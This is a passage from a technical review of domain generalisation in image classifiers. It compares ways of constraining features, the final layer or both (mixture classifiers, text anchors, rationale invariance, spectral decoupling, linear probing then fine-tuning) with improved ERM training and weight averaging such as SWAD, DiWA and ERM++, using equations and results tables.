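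$$p(z\mid c)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_{ci}\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_{ci},\Sigma_{ci}),$$

where $\pi_{ci}$ is the share of the class in cluster $i$. They tried two, three and five clusters per class.

Suppose a single feature is near $-2$ for houses in sketches, near $+2$ for houses in photographs, and near 0 for dogs in both. Two linear logits can cross only once, so a linear layer can't assign both ends of the line to houses and the middle to dogs. A mixture model can do this by giving houses a cluster at each end. If every cluster has variance 1, an image at 1.5 has a relative density of 0.44 under the house model and 0.32 under the dog model, so the classifier correctly chooses house. Feature alignment would instead move the two house clusters together, which might discard useful information.

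GCDG updates the extractor and the classifier together at each step, with no layers frozen. Before each update, it passes images through the extractor, compresses their features to 64 or 1,024 numbers with an extra layer, and assigns them to clusters in roughly equal shares. GCDG also swaps some feature values between images of the same class to disrupt spurious correlations. It swaps the features that contribute least to the classification, which is questionable because a spurious feature can be the strongest predictor in training, as colour is on Colored MNIST.

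Across five datasets, Long and colleagues report average accuracies of 60.2% for ERM with a linear layer, 60.5% for ERM with a small nonlinear network, and 63.3% for GCDG. GCDG's result also reflects the swapping and the balanced clusters. On PACS, the mixture alone scored 82.0%, compared with 80.7% for the linear layer and 81.4% for the nonlinear network, so the form of the classifier accounts for less than half of GCDG's total gain of 2.7 points. The full method gained 6.5 points on sketches but lost 3.7 on photographs. Because the extractor was trained along with each classifier, these comparisons don't show how much of the difference comes from the final layer and how much from the features.

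### Holding the final layer fixed

Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, do the reverse of DARE: they fix the final layer and train everything below it. For each class $c$, the text half of CLIP converts the phrase "a photo of a [class]" into a vector $t_c$, called an anchor. The network then learns image features $z$ that point towards the right anchor:

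$$\ell_{\text{sem}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z,t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{c}\exp(\cos(z,t_c)/\tau)} .$$

With the features scaled to length 1, this is a linear final layer whose weights never change. Only the anchors stay frozen throughout. The image encoder trains, and so does a small transformer that maps its output into the space of the anchors. (On OfficeHome, the encoder stays frozen for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps.)

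Text is used because a phrase such as "a photo of a house" gives the same target for every image of a house, whatever its style. Lyou and colleagues measured how much information about the domain the outputs of several pretrained encoders contain. They found a substantial amount for image encoders and almost none for text encoders, even when the captions mentioned the style.

Two more terms, derived from an information bottleneck, act on the average feature vector of each class in a batch. One rotates the average towards its anchor. The other lengthens the average by making the individual vectors point the same way. The average of two vectors of length 1 has length 0.71 if they are at right angles and length 1 if they are identical.

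Lyou and colleagues also tested whether the anchors need to stay fixed, and whether they need to come from text. These are the accuracies for their full loss with ResNet-50:

| Anchors | OfficeHome, trainable | OfficeHome, fixed | PACS, trainable | PACS, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 75.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 95.5% |
| CLIP text | 77.2% | 79.0% | 95.2% | 96.9% |

Fixing the anchors helped in all four comparisons that used Lyou and colleagues' own loss. With an ordinary contrastive loss the results were mixed, and fixing the CLIP anchors lowered accuracy on OfficeHome from 74.6% to 73.4%. They believe trainable anchors absorb details of the training domains, which fits the results for their own loss.

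The success of random anchors agrees with the argument in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that an extractor can adapt to almost any fixed classifier. The meaning of the text matters more when there are many similar classes. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, random anchors reached 36.4% accuracy, while CLIP's anchors reached 58.3%. On OfficeHome, anchors from a language model trained without images did as well as CLIP's, so the benefit there doesn't seem to depend on CLIP's training on images.

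The method averaged 75.4% over the five usual datasets with ResNet-50, seven points above the best earlier method in the comparison. This gain is unusually large for the field and needs independent replication. With the first loss alone, the anchored network scored 73.4% on OfficeHome and 35.5% on DomainNet. Adding only the term that pulls each class's features together raised these scores to 78.9% and 57.6%, so most of the improvement came from a constraint on the features rather than from the fixed anchors.

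## The case for constraining features and final layer together

Chen and colleagues constrain the features and the final layer together. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, so a feature's influence depends on both its value and its weight. A penalty on features alone does not distinguish a feature that gets almost no weight from one that determines the class. A penalty on logits takes the weights into account, but each logit is a sum, so different features can produce the same logit for two images.

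Their method, rationale invariance, penalises differences in the separate products of features and weights.

### The rationale matrix

Let $z_j$ be feature $j$ of an image and $W_{jk}$ the weight that the final layer gives this feature in the logit for class $k$. The rationale matrix contains every product:

$$R_{jk}=W_{jk}\,z_j,\qquad \text{logit}_k=\sum_j R_{jk}.$$

ResNet-18 has 512 features and PACS has seven classes, so each image gets a matrix of 3,584 numbers. The matrix includes entries for the wrong classes because softmax compares all the logits.

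The penalty pulls each image's matrix towards the average matrix for its class. For a batch of $N$ images,

$$\Omega_{\text{rat}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert R_n-\bar R_{y_n}\rVert^2 .$$

Averaging over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so Chen and colleagues keep a running mean for each class:

$$\bar R_k\leftarrow(1-m)\,\bar R_k+m\,\hat R_k,$$

where $\hat R_k$ is the average for class $k$ in the current batch and $m$ lies between 0.0001 and 0.1.

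In each training step, the computer passes the batch through the extractor, multiplies the features by the final layer's weights, and updates the running mean of every class in the batch. It then adds $\alpha\,\Omega_{\text{rat}}$ to the classification loss and updates the extractor and the final layer together. The running means are fixed targets within the step, so no gradient flows through them. The method uses class labels but no domain labels, so it pulls two photographs of dogs together in the same way as a photograph of a dog and a sketch of one.

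### How the three penalties differ

Suppose the class mean uses the current weights, so that $\bar R_{jk}=W_{jk}\bar z_j$, and let $d_j=z_j-\bar z_j$ be the difference between an image's feature and the class average. The penalties for one image are then

$$\text{features: }\sum_j d_j^2,\qquad \text{logits: }\sum_k\Big(\sum_j W_{jk}d_j\Big)^2,\qquad \text{rationale: }\sum_j\Big(\sum_k W_{jk}^2\Big)d_j^2 .$$

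The rationale penalty is therefore the feature penalty with each feature's term multiplied by the sum of that feature's squared weights in the final layer. It also equals the logit penalty without the terms that multiply different features' deviations together, which allow deviations to cancel.

Two small cases with one class show the difference. The table gives each penalty averaged over two images.

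| | Weights (1, 1), features (4, 1) and (1, 4) | Weights (1, 0), features (1, 0) and (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 |
| Feature penalty | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Logit penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Rationale penalty | 4.5 | 0 |

In the first case, the images get the same logit for different reasons, which the logit penalty doesn't detect. In the second, they differ only in a feature that has no effect on the logit, but the feature penalty still penalises the difference. The rationale penalty applies only in the first case.

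Shrinking the final layer's weights also lowers the rationale penalty. Halving them cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the features any more alike. It also halves the logits, which makes the network less confident, and the classification loss normally counteracts this. As with CORAL, a network can lower the feature penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging the weights to compensate. Doing so doesn't change the rationale penalty, because each product of a feature and its weight stays the same.

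The formula is only approximate during training because the running mean includes products computed with earlier weights. With $m=0.0001$, about 61% of the initial mean remains after 5,000 steps. A change in the final layer then moves every product away from the old mean, so the penalty also slows the final layer's training.

A more basic objection is that images of one class can deserve the same label for different reasons. If some tumours are recognisable by the shape of their cells and others by how the cells are arranged, the penalty discourages using both signs. The penalty also doesn't distinguish stable features from spurious ones. On Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images and shape in 75%. If both features take the values $\pm1$ and have a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for shape, because colour varies less within a class.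 The penalty therefore doesn't push the network to replace colour with shape. Chen and colleagues did not include Colored MNIST in their experiments.

### The comparison on three datasets

To compare the three penalties, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with each of them in turn, always using a running class mean as the target. These are the accuracies, with the reported standard deviations:

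| Penalty | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 60.6 ± 0.2 | 35.3 ± 0.1 | 58.6 |
| Features | 81.1 ± 0.5 | 62.6 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 0.1 | 59.8 |
| Logits | 81.5 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 0.2 | 35.3 ± 0.3 | 59.7 |
| Rationale | 82.8 ± 0.3 | 63.3 ± 0.1 | 36.0 ± 0.2 | 60.7 |

The ranking fits the argument for constraining both together, but the rationale penalty leads the other two penalties by only about one point. Its lead is clearest on PACS, where more than half of its advantage over the logit penalty comes from the sketches (76.7% against 73.9%). On DomainNet, it beats the feature penalty by 0.2 points, about the size of the spread.

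Two-dimensional plots of the rationale matrices on PACS give some support for the proposed mechanism. Images of the same class still formed separate groups by domain with the logit penalty, as they did with ERM, but the domains were mostly mixed with the feature or rationale penalty. Such plots can distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than a measurement on the full matrices would be.

Tuning could account for some of the lead. Chen and colleagues drew $\alpha$ from the range 0.001 to 0.1 and kept the same settings for the other penalties. But the penalties add up different quantities, so a range that suits products of features and weights may not suit features or logits. On PACS, setting $\alpha$ outside the tuning range lowered the rationale penalty's accuracy to 80.7% with $\alpha=0.0001$ and 80.9% with $\alpha=1$, both below the scores of the two rival penalties.

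The feature and logit penalties built for the comparison were also not the strongest available. Chen and colleagues separately tested CORAL, which constrains only features, and spectral decoupling, an existing penalty on the size of the logits. Averaged over the same three datasets, CORAL scored 60.1% and spectral decoupling 60.4%. Both beat the penalties built for the comparison, and spectral decoupling came within 0.3 points of rationale invariance. So the experiment is decent evidence that products work better than features or logits within one design, but much weaker evidence that a method has to constrain both the features and the final layer to do well. Chen and colleagues were also testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

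*Supplementary Material for Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* reports a test of adding the feature and logit penalties together instead of using the rationale penalty. The combination scored 82.1% on PACS, higher than either penalty alone but 0.7 points below the rationale penalty. Most of that gap again comes from the sketches. Averaged over the other three domains, the combination scored 84.5% and the rationale penalty 84.8%. The combination used a single $\alpha$ for both terms, so tuning them separately might close the gap. Constraining both the features and the final layer seems to help on PACS, but the case for doing it through their products is less certain.

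With ResNet-50, rationale invariance averaged 64.2% over five datasets, compared with 62.8% for ERM and 63.9% for both CORAL and spectral decoupling. Nearly all of its lead over those two methods comes from TerraIncognita, where it scored 47.8% and they scored 46.1% and 46.4%. These scores had spreads of one to two points. CORAL did better than rationale invariance on PACS, and both methods did better on OfficeHome.

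### Results on WILDS

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on four WILDS datasets: the tumour patches, iWildCam (animals photographed by 324 camera traps), RxRx1 (microscope images of cells from 51 experimental batches) and FMoW (satellite images from different regions and years). They reran ERM themselves, which changed the comparison considerably.

| Dataset and score | ERM, public leaderboard | ERM, rerun | Rationale invariance |
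|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 80.1 ± 3.9 | 90.6 ± 2.9 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 71.6 ± 2.5 | 70.5 ± 4.3 | 70.9 ± 2.8 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 29.9 ± 0.3 | 30.0 ± 0.3 |
| FMoW, worst-case accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 33.0 ± 1.3 | 36.1 ± 1.5 |

On Camelyon17, rationale invariance scores 20 points above the published ERM result, but ERM itself gained about half of that when Chen and colleagues reran it. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the gain. Their table gives only leaderboard scores for the other methods, so CORAL's 59.5% is weak evidence of how it would do in the same setup.

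The remaining 10.5 points are a large gain. Chen and colleagues averaged ten runs, which gives the difference a standard error of about 1.5 points, so random seeds are unlikely to explain it. The gain on FMoW is smaller and is based on three runs.

The method made almost no difference on the other two datasets. Chen and colleagues blame the rare species in iWildCam. If a class has very few images, its running mean comes mostly from those same images, so each image is already close to its target and the penalty has little effect.

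### Spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling penalises the size of the logits and does not use class means. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Gradient Starvation* to counter a side effect of the usual classification loss. Once a network classifies an image confidently with one feature, that image contributes almost no gradient, and the network may never learn the other features that predict its label.

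With two classes, labels $y_i=\pm1$ and one logit $s_i$ per image, the loss is

$$\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_is_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

The gradient of the first term with respect to $s_i$ has size $1/(1+e^{y_is_i})$. This is 0.27 when the logit for a correctly classified image is 1, but only 0.007 when it is 5. If colour alone brings most images to a logit of 5, the gradient left for learning shape is forty times smaller than at a logit of 1. The second term penalises large logits. With $\lambda=0.1$, the total loss for an image is lowest at a logit of about 1.6, and relying more on colour to push the logit higher increases the loss.

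Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation formally. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $r_j$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{d r_j}{d(a_i^2)}<0 .$$

The stronger of two coupled features provably starves the weaker one in a simplified, linearised network with two classes and a penalty on large weights. Replacing the weight penalty with the logit penalty removes the coupling from the equations that describe training.

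On Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues report 23.7% test accuracy for ERM and 68.4% for spectral decoupling. IRM reached 67.1%, but it needs to know which domain each image came from. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as ERM's, while IRM's was 49.6%. But its colour-based predictions were less confident than ERM's, so shape usually determined the output when both were present.

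Starvation can't fully explain this result, because even the best classifier for the pooled training data, which uses both colour and shape, follows colour when the two conflict. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method with access to the test domain, which probably selected a penalty strong enough for shape to outweigh colour. They say the result shows only that the penalty can control which features a network uses.

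On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This experiment used a variant that pulls the logits towards a chosen value $\gamma$ instead of zero, with a separate $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ for each class, so there are four settings to tune for two classes. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) uses both this variant and the original, and in one experiment tunes the four-setting version directly on the test data.

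Chen and colleagues selected models using only the training domains, so their DomainBed results are better evidence that the penalty is useful without such information. With ResNet-18, spectral decoupling averaged 59.7% over five datasets, compared with 58.1% for ERM and 60.3% for rationale invariance. These experiments trained the whole network, so the penalty could change the extractor too.

### Linear probing before fine-tuning

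The extractor and the final layer can also affect each other when the loss has no penalty term. Most researchers start from a pretrained extractor and attach a new final layer. They can then train only the final layer (linear probing) or the whole network (fine-tuning). In fine-tuning, the gradient reaches the extractor through the final layer's weights, which are random at first. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) argues that this damages good features.

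A network with two inputs and one feature illustrates this. Suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$ and the pretrained feature is $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, so the feature equals the correct output. The final layer multiplies the feature by $v$. In all the training data, $x_2=0$.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and finds $v=1$, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=1$, but $b_2$ gets no gradient because $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays constant. If $v$ starts at 0, training ends with $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$. The network fits the training data perfectly but multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 instead of 1. If $v$ starts at 3, $v$ ends at 2.85, and the error in a domain where $x_2$ varies is much larger.

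The proposed remedy is to do linear probing first, then fine-tune from the resulting final layer. In the example, $v$ then starts at 1 and the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with a linear extractor. Let $v_0$ be the initial final layer, $v_\star$ the ideal one and $w_\star$ the ideal weights on the raw inputs. At every point during fine-tuning, the squared error $L$ in the new domain satisfies

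$$\sqrt{L}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\big)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right),\qquad \varphi^2=\big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big| .$$

$\varphi$ measures how poorly the final layer is aligned with the ideal one at initialisation, $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features, and $k$ is the number of features. $\theta$ is the angle between the directions the features use and those missing from the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the new domain varies in its least variable direction. If $\epsilon$ is large, the bound is vacuous, so the theorem supports linear probing only when the pretrained features are already good. It also applies only if the new domain varies in directions absent from training.

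Their experiments covered ten shifts, including sketches to other styles and American to African and European satellite images. The averages were:

| Training | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten shifts, and both of those test sets were designed to resemble the original data closely. Using the shifted data to choose the best time to stop fine-tuning raised fine-tuning's average to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way.

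The measured change in features fits the theory less neatly. On one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but in the theory, the features of inputs entirely outside the training directions don't move at all. Linear probing before fine-tuning had a much clearer effect, reducing both movements to about 0.001.

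### Later work on the two-stage method

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason why probing first protects the features. Linear probing makes the final layer's weights much larger. In their approximation, doubling those weights doubles the change in the features at each step but quadruples the resulting change in the logits. Fine-tuning can therefore fit the labels with a smaller change to the features. The larger weights can also make the network's probabilities less accurate, though dividing the logits by a suitable constant afterwards corrects this.

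Protecting the features isn't always desirable. If the final layer already classifies all the training data correctly after probing, little gradient remains to adapt the features. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) therefore treats the length of the probing stage as a setting to tune, and recommends stopping that stage earlier when the task requires more adaptation.

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on similar photographs from a dataset called STL. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.6% and the two-stage method 87.8%. Kumar and colleagues had reported 82.4% and 90.7% for the same shift, so the result seems to depend heavily on how well researchers tune ordinary fine-tuning. Trivedi and colleagues confirmed a large benefit on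 DomainNet, where fine-tuning scored 45.2% and the two-stage method 79.9%. But linear probing alone scored 80.1%, so the second stage added nothing. They also needed very small learning rates in the second stage to get acceptable results.

Across the three datasets, the two-stage method had the best average rank for accuracy, but fine-tuning ranked better on deliberately manipulated images. Results on molecules are mixed too. In *RoFt-Mol* (2025), which compares ways of fine-tuning networks pretrained on molecular graphs, the two-stage method's average rank ranged from 2.8 to 5.2 across settings.

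*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) conflicts most directly with Kumar and colleagues. It compares seven ways of adapting a pretrained network across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest robustness to new domains, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. The theory allows for this result if the pretrained features were not good enough for the task, since linear probing cannot improve them. But a researcher who has no data from the new domain can't easily check whether the features are good enough before choosing a method.

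## The case for ordinary training and whole-network averaging

Many of the gains reported for constraints are only one or two points, and several shrank when somebody reran the baseline. Sceptics conclude that, with equal tuning, no constraint on the features, the final layer or both reliably beats ERM. They would rather improve the training recipe and start from a better pretrained network. Anything they add to ERM usually acts on all the weights at once.

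### DomainBed's comparison

The sceptical view goes back to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built DomainBed because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. The first release compared ERM with eight other algorithms, including CORAL, DANN and IRM, on Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Each domain in Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits turned by a different angle.

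For each algorithm and test domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty's weight, and trains a network with each. It uses 80% of each domain for training and final testing, and the other 20% for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, to measure how much the ranking depends on luck in the search. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

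Except on the digit datasets, which used small networks, every algorithm used ResNet-50 and the same random crops, flips and colour changes. ERM scored 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on OfficeHome, compared with 84.5% and 65.5% for the best earlier results they cite. They suspect that the larger network, altered images and careful tuning explain the improvement, and they accept that other methods might also improve with the same treatment.

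### Choosing a model without test data

A researcher who has trained 20 networks has to pick one without knowing how well each will perform in the new domain. DomainBed implements three rules for making this choice.

**Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. This assumes that the new domain resembles them.

**Leave-one-domain-out validation** takes each combination of settings and trains one network per training domain, leaving that domain out and measuring accuracy on it. It then picks the settings with the best average accuracy and retrains on all the training domains. This assumes that the training domains and new domains are samples from the same population.

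**Test-domain validation** picks the network that does best on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark a method, but the results suggest what better selection might achieve. They allow each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each combination of settings, and forbid using the test domain to decide when to stop training.

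These are the average accuracies over all seven datasets:

| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | DANN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.1% | 68.2% | 69.2% |

IRM ranks eighth of the nine algorithms with training-domain validation and second with test-domain validation. The rise comes from Colored MNIST, where test-domain validation lifts IRM from 51.8% to 70.2% but ERM only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM still averages 1.8 points below ERM. Colored MNIST also explains most of the drop in accuracy with leave-one-domain-out validation, as ERM loses 17.8 points there and less than three on every other dataset.

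The same dataset shows why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an algorithm incomplete if it doesn't specify a selection rule. IRM with an unspecified $\lambda$ is a family of methods that includes ERM, at $\lambda=0$. When the test domain reverses the link between colour and label, a network that follows colour still does better on held-out training images than one that follows shape, so training-domain validation favours a $\lambda$ too small to matter. Holding out one of the two training domains for validation also favours the colour classifier that IRM was designed to avoid, because a network that learns colour from one domain scores 80% or 90% on the other.

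Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing the settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the weights, and that it needs its own assumption about the new domain. ERM also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which nobody can test in advance.

### Averaging weights along one run

ERM could have performed better in DomainBed. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) found in *SWAD* that 5,000 training steps were too few for DomainNet. Tripling the number of steps raised ERM's accuracy on that dataset from 40.9% to 44.0%, above the 41.5% that CORAL had reached with the shorter schedule. Over the five datasets other than the digits, their ERM averaged 64.2%, compared with DomainBed's published scores of 63.3% for ERM, 64.5% for CORAL and 61.6% for IRM. CORAL might also have gained from longer training, so we can't tell from these results which method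 is better, but they show that a change in the training recipe can easily affect accuracy more than a constraint does.

Their method, Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely (SWAD), trains a network with ERM and averages its weights over many consecutive steps:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t .$$

Here $\theta_t$ contains all the weights after step $t$, including those of the final layer. Averaging starts at $t_s$, when the loss on held-out training-domain images first stops falling, and ends at $t_e$, when that loss has risen well above its value at $t_s$. An older method, stochastic weight averaging, collects weights only once every few passes through the data. It therefore collects too few samples when training is short, and it can include weights from after the network has started to overfit.

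Cha and colleagues attribute the benefit to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Suppose the training loss depends on one weight, $\theta$, and equals $50\theta^2$ in a sharp valley and $\theta^2$ in a flat one. If a new domain shifts each valley by 0.1, the loss at $\theta = 0$ is 0.5 in the sharp valley and 0.01 in the flat one. Training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, and averaging the weights from several points in training moves them towards its centre.

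They support this with a bound on the loss in a new domain $T$. If $\hat R$ is the average training loss and the loss for one image is at most 1, then with high probability

$$R_T(\theta)<\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta)+\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}\mathrm{Div}(e,T)+\text{a sampling term}.$$

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights, so it is small in a flat region. But $\mathrm{Div}$ compares the raw inputs of the domains and doesn't depend on the weights. When the domains barely overlap, the second term is close to 1 and the bound, like the one from Shui and colleagues, guarantees almost nothing. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same in every domain.

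The experimental results are more convincing. SWAD averaged 66.9% over the five datasets with ResNet-50, 2.7 points above the rerun of ERM. Cha and colleagues also compared SWAD on PACS with methods that improve accuracy on the training domains. CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another, raised training-domain accuracy from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered accuracy in new domains from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%. The CutMix result qualifies Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suggestion that standard techniques for improving ordinary test accuracy also work well in new domains.

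Adding CORAL's alignment penalty to SWAD gave 67.3%, 0.4 points more than SWAD's averaging alone. Cha and colleagues did not retune CORAL for the combination. They see the gain as a sign that reducing domain differences and finding flat regions can complement each other.

### Averaging separate runs

Weights from one run are similar to one another, which limits what averaging them can achieve. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore average $M$ networks from separate training runs. (Ramé also led the work on Fishr.) Their method is called DiWA:

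$$\theta_{\text{DiWA}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m .$$

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of several networks may not produce a working network. But if the weights are close together, the averaged network's output is approximately the average of the individual networks' outputs. DiWA keeps the weights close by starting every run from the same pretrained extractor and the same final layer, and by varying settings such as the learning rate only moderately. With extreme settings or different initial final layers, the averaged network can do worse than the individual networks.

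Ramé and colleagues use this approximation to split the expected squared error in a new domain into four parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all possible runs. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction differs from that average, and the covariance measures how far two runs deviate from it together. The fourth part grows with the distance between the networks' weights.

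Suppose the variance is 4 and $M$ is 20. If the networks are snapshots of one run with a covariance of 3, the variance and covariance terms add up to $0.2+2.85=3.05$. If they come from separate runs with a covariance of 1, the terms add up to $0.2+0.95=1.15$. The bias is the same in both cases, so averaging more networks can't correct a mistake they all make.

Ramé and colleagues prove that variance rises with the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between training and test inputs, for very wide networks that treat different training images as almost unrelated. Averaging reduces variance, so it should help when images look different in a new domain but their labels follow the same rule. If the relation between image and label changes instead, the bias rises, and averaging does not change it.

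They consider flatness an incomplete explanation because it does not reduce the difference between domains, which is part of Cha and colleagues' bound. They also point to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains directly for flatness but scored only 64.5%. That is weak evidence against flatness, because Cha and colleagues measured the loss around each solution on PACS and found that SWAD's solutions were flatter than SAM's. Stronger evidence is that combining SAM with SWAD gave 65.5%, less than SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM makes the averaged weights too similar, which fits the variance argument.

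Ramé and colleagues compared the options with the same ResNet-50, fitting the final layer on frozen features before fine-tuning. These are the averages over the five datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs on validation data | 65.6% |
| Weights averaged along one run | 67.1% |
| Predictions averaged over 20 runs | 67.2% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 68.0% |

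Averaging along one run gives 1.5 of the 2.4 points, so most of the benefit doesn't require separate runs. But the 20 runs require little extra computation for anyone who already trains 20 networks to find good settings and would otherwise discard 19 of them. After training, DiWA also runs only one network on each image, whereas averaging predictions requires running all 20.

DiWA can also add networks one at a time, in order of validation accuracy, and keep only those that improve the average. Ramé and colleagues describe this version as similar to model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues developed as an alternative to keeping only the best network from a search. Wortsman's group tested model soups on shifted versions of ImageNet, so the two papers' evidence comes from different kinds of data.

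Averaging also reduced the advantage of a feature constraint. Ramé and colleagues used OfficeHome's art images as the test domain, where single networks scored 64.4% with CORAL and 62.9% with ERM. When they averaged networks from 20 runs, the scores were 67.7% and 67.3%. The best result, 69.1%, came from averaging a mix of 60 networks trained with ERM, CORAL or a method that blends images from different domains. Averaging 60 ERM networks gave 67.7%. The constraint may therefore have helped more by adding variety among the networks than by enforcing invariance.

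Some of DiWA's benefit comes from its features. When Ramé and colleagues froze the feature extractors and refitted the final layers on a fifth of the art images, accuracy was 70.4% with DiWA's features and 68.0% with ERM's.

### Improving the baseline itself

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, argue that domain generalisation mostly depends on not overfitting the training domains and not forgetting what the network learned in pretraining. Their recipe keeps ERM's loss and adds no penalty, but changes several other parts of training.

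The recipe first trains on 80% of the data to find how long to train. Whenever validation accuracy stops improving, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value, and training stops at the third such plateau. The recipe then retrains the network on all the data with the same schedule. It also fits the new final layer for several hundred steps before training the other weights, averages the weights over the course of training, and uses better pretrained weights. For ResNet-50, it lets the normalisation layers adapt during training. For a vision transformer, it updates only the attention layers.

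With ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9%, compared with 64.2% for ERM. Retraining on all the data accounts for 1.2 points of this gain, mainly because it raised accuracy on DomainNet from 45.8% to 50.8%. ERM++ scored slightly higher than DiWA, but it used different pretrained weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training recipe.

The difference in starting weights matters even more for the vision transformer, where ERM++ reached 78.6% and ERM 61.1%. ERM started from CLIP and ERM++ from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels. MIRO had already reached 73.7% from CLIP, so most of the gap can be closed without changing the pretrained network. The choice of pretraining data also raises the question of how much they overlap with the test images.

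Constraining the features adds less to this stronger baseline. MIRO added 1.7 points to ERM but only 0.5 to ERM++. With ERM++, it gained 2.2 points on TerraIncognita but lost one point on PACS. Teterwak and colleagues see the results as a challenge to the need for complex methods, though a constraint can still be worth adding on some datasets.

### Penalising individual weights

Researchers can also constrain the weights directly. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, look for weights whose influence on the loss differs between domains. For each weight $\theta_k$ and training domain $e$, they compute a sensitivity and then compare it across domains:

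$$s_k^{(e)}=\mathbb{E}_{p_e}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_k}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad c_k=\frac{\text{standard deviation of } s_k^{(e)} \text{ over domains}}{\text{mean of } s_k^{(e)} \text{ over domains}} .$$

A weight with sensitivities of 1, 1 and 1 in three domains has $c_k=0$. A weight with sensitivities of 0.2, 1 and 1.8 has $c_k=0.65$. If $R$ is the pooled classification loss, the penalty is

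$$\Omega_{\text{DSP}}=\sum_k c_k\Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta_k}\Big)^2 .$$
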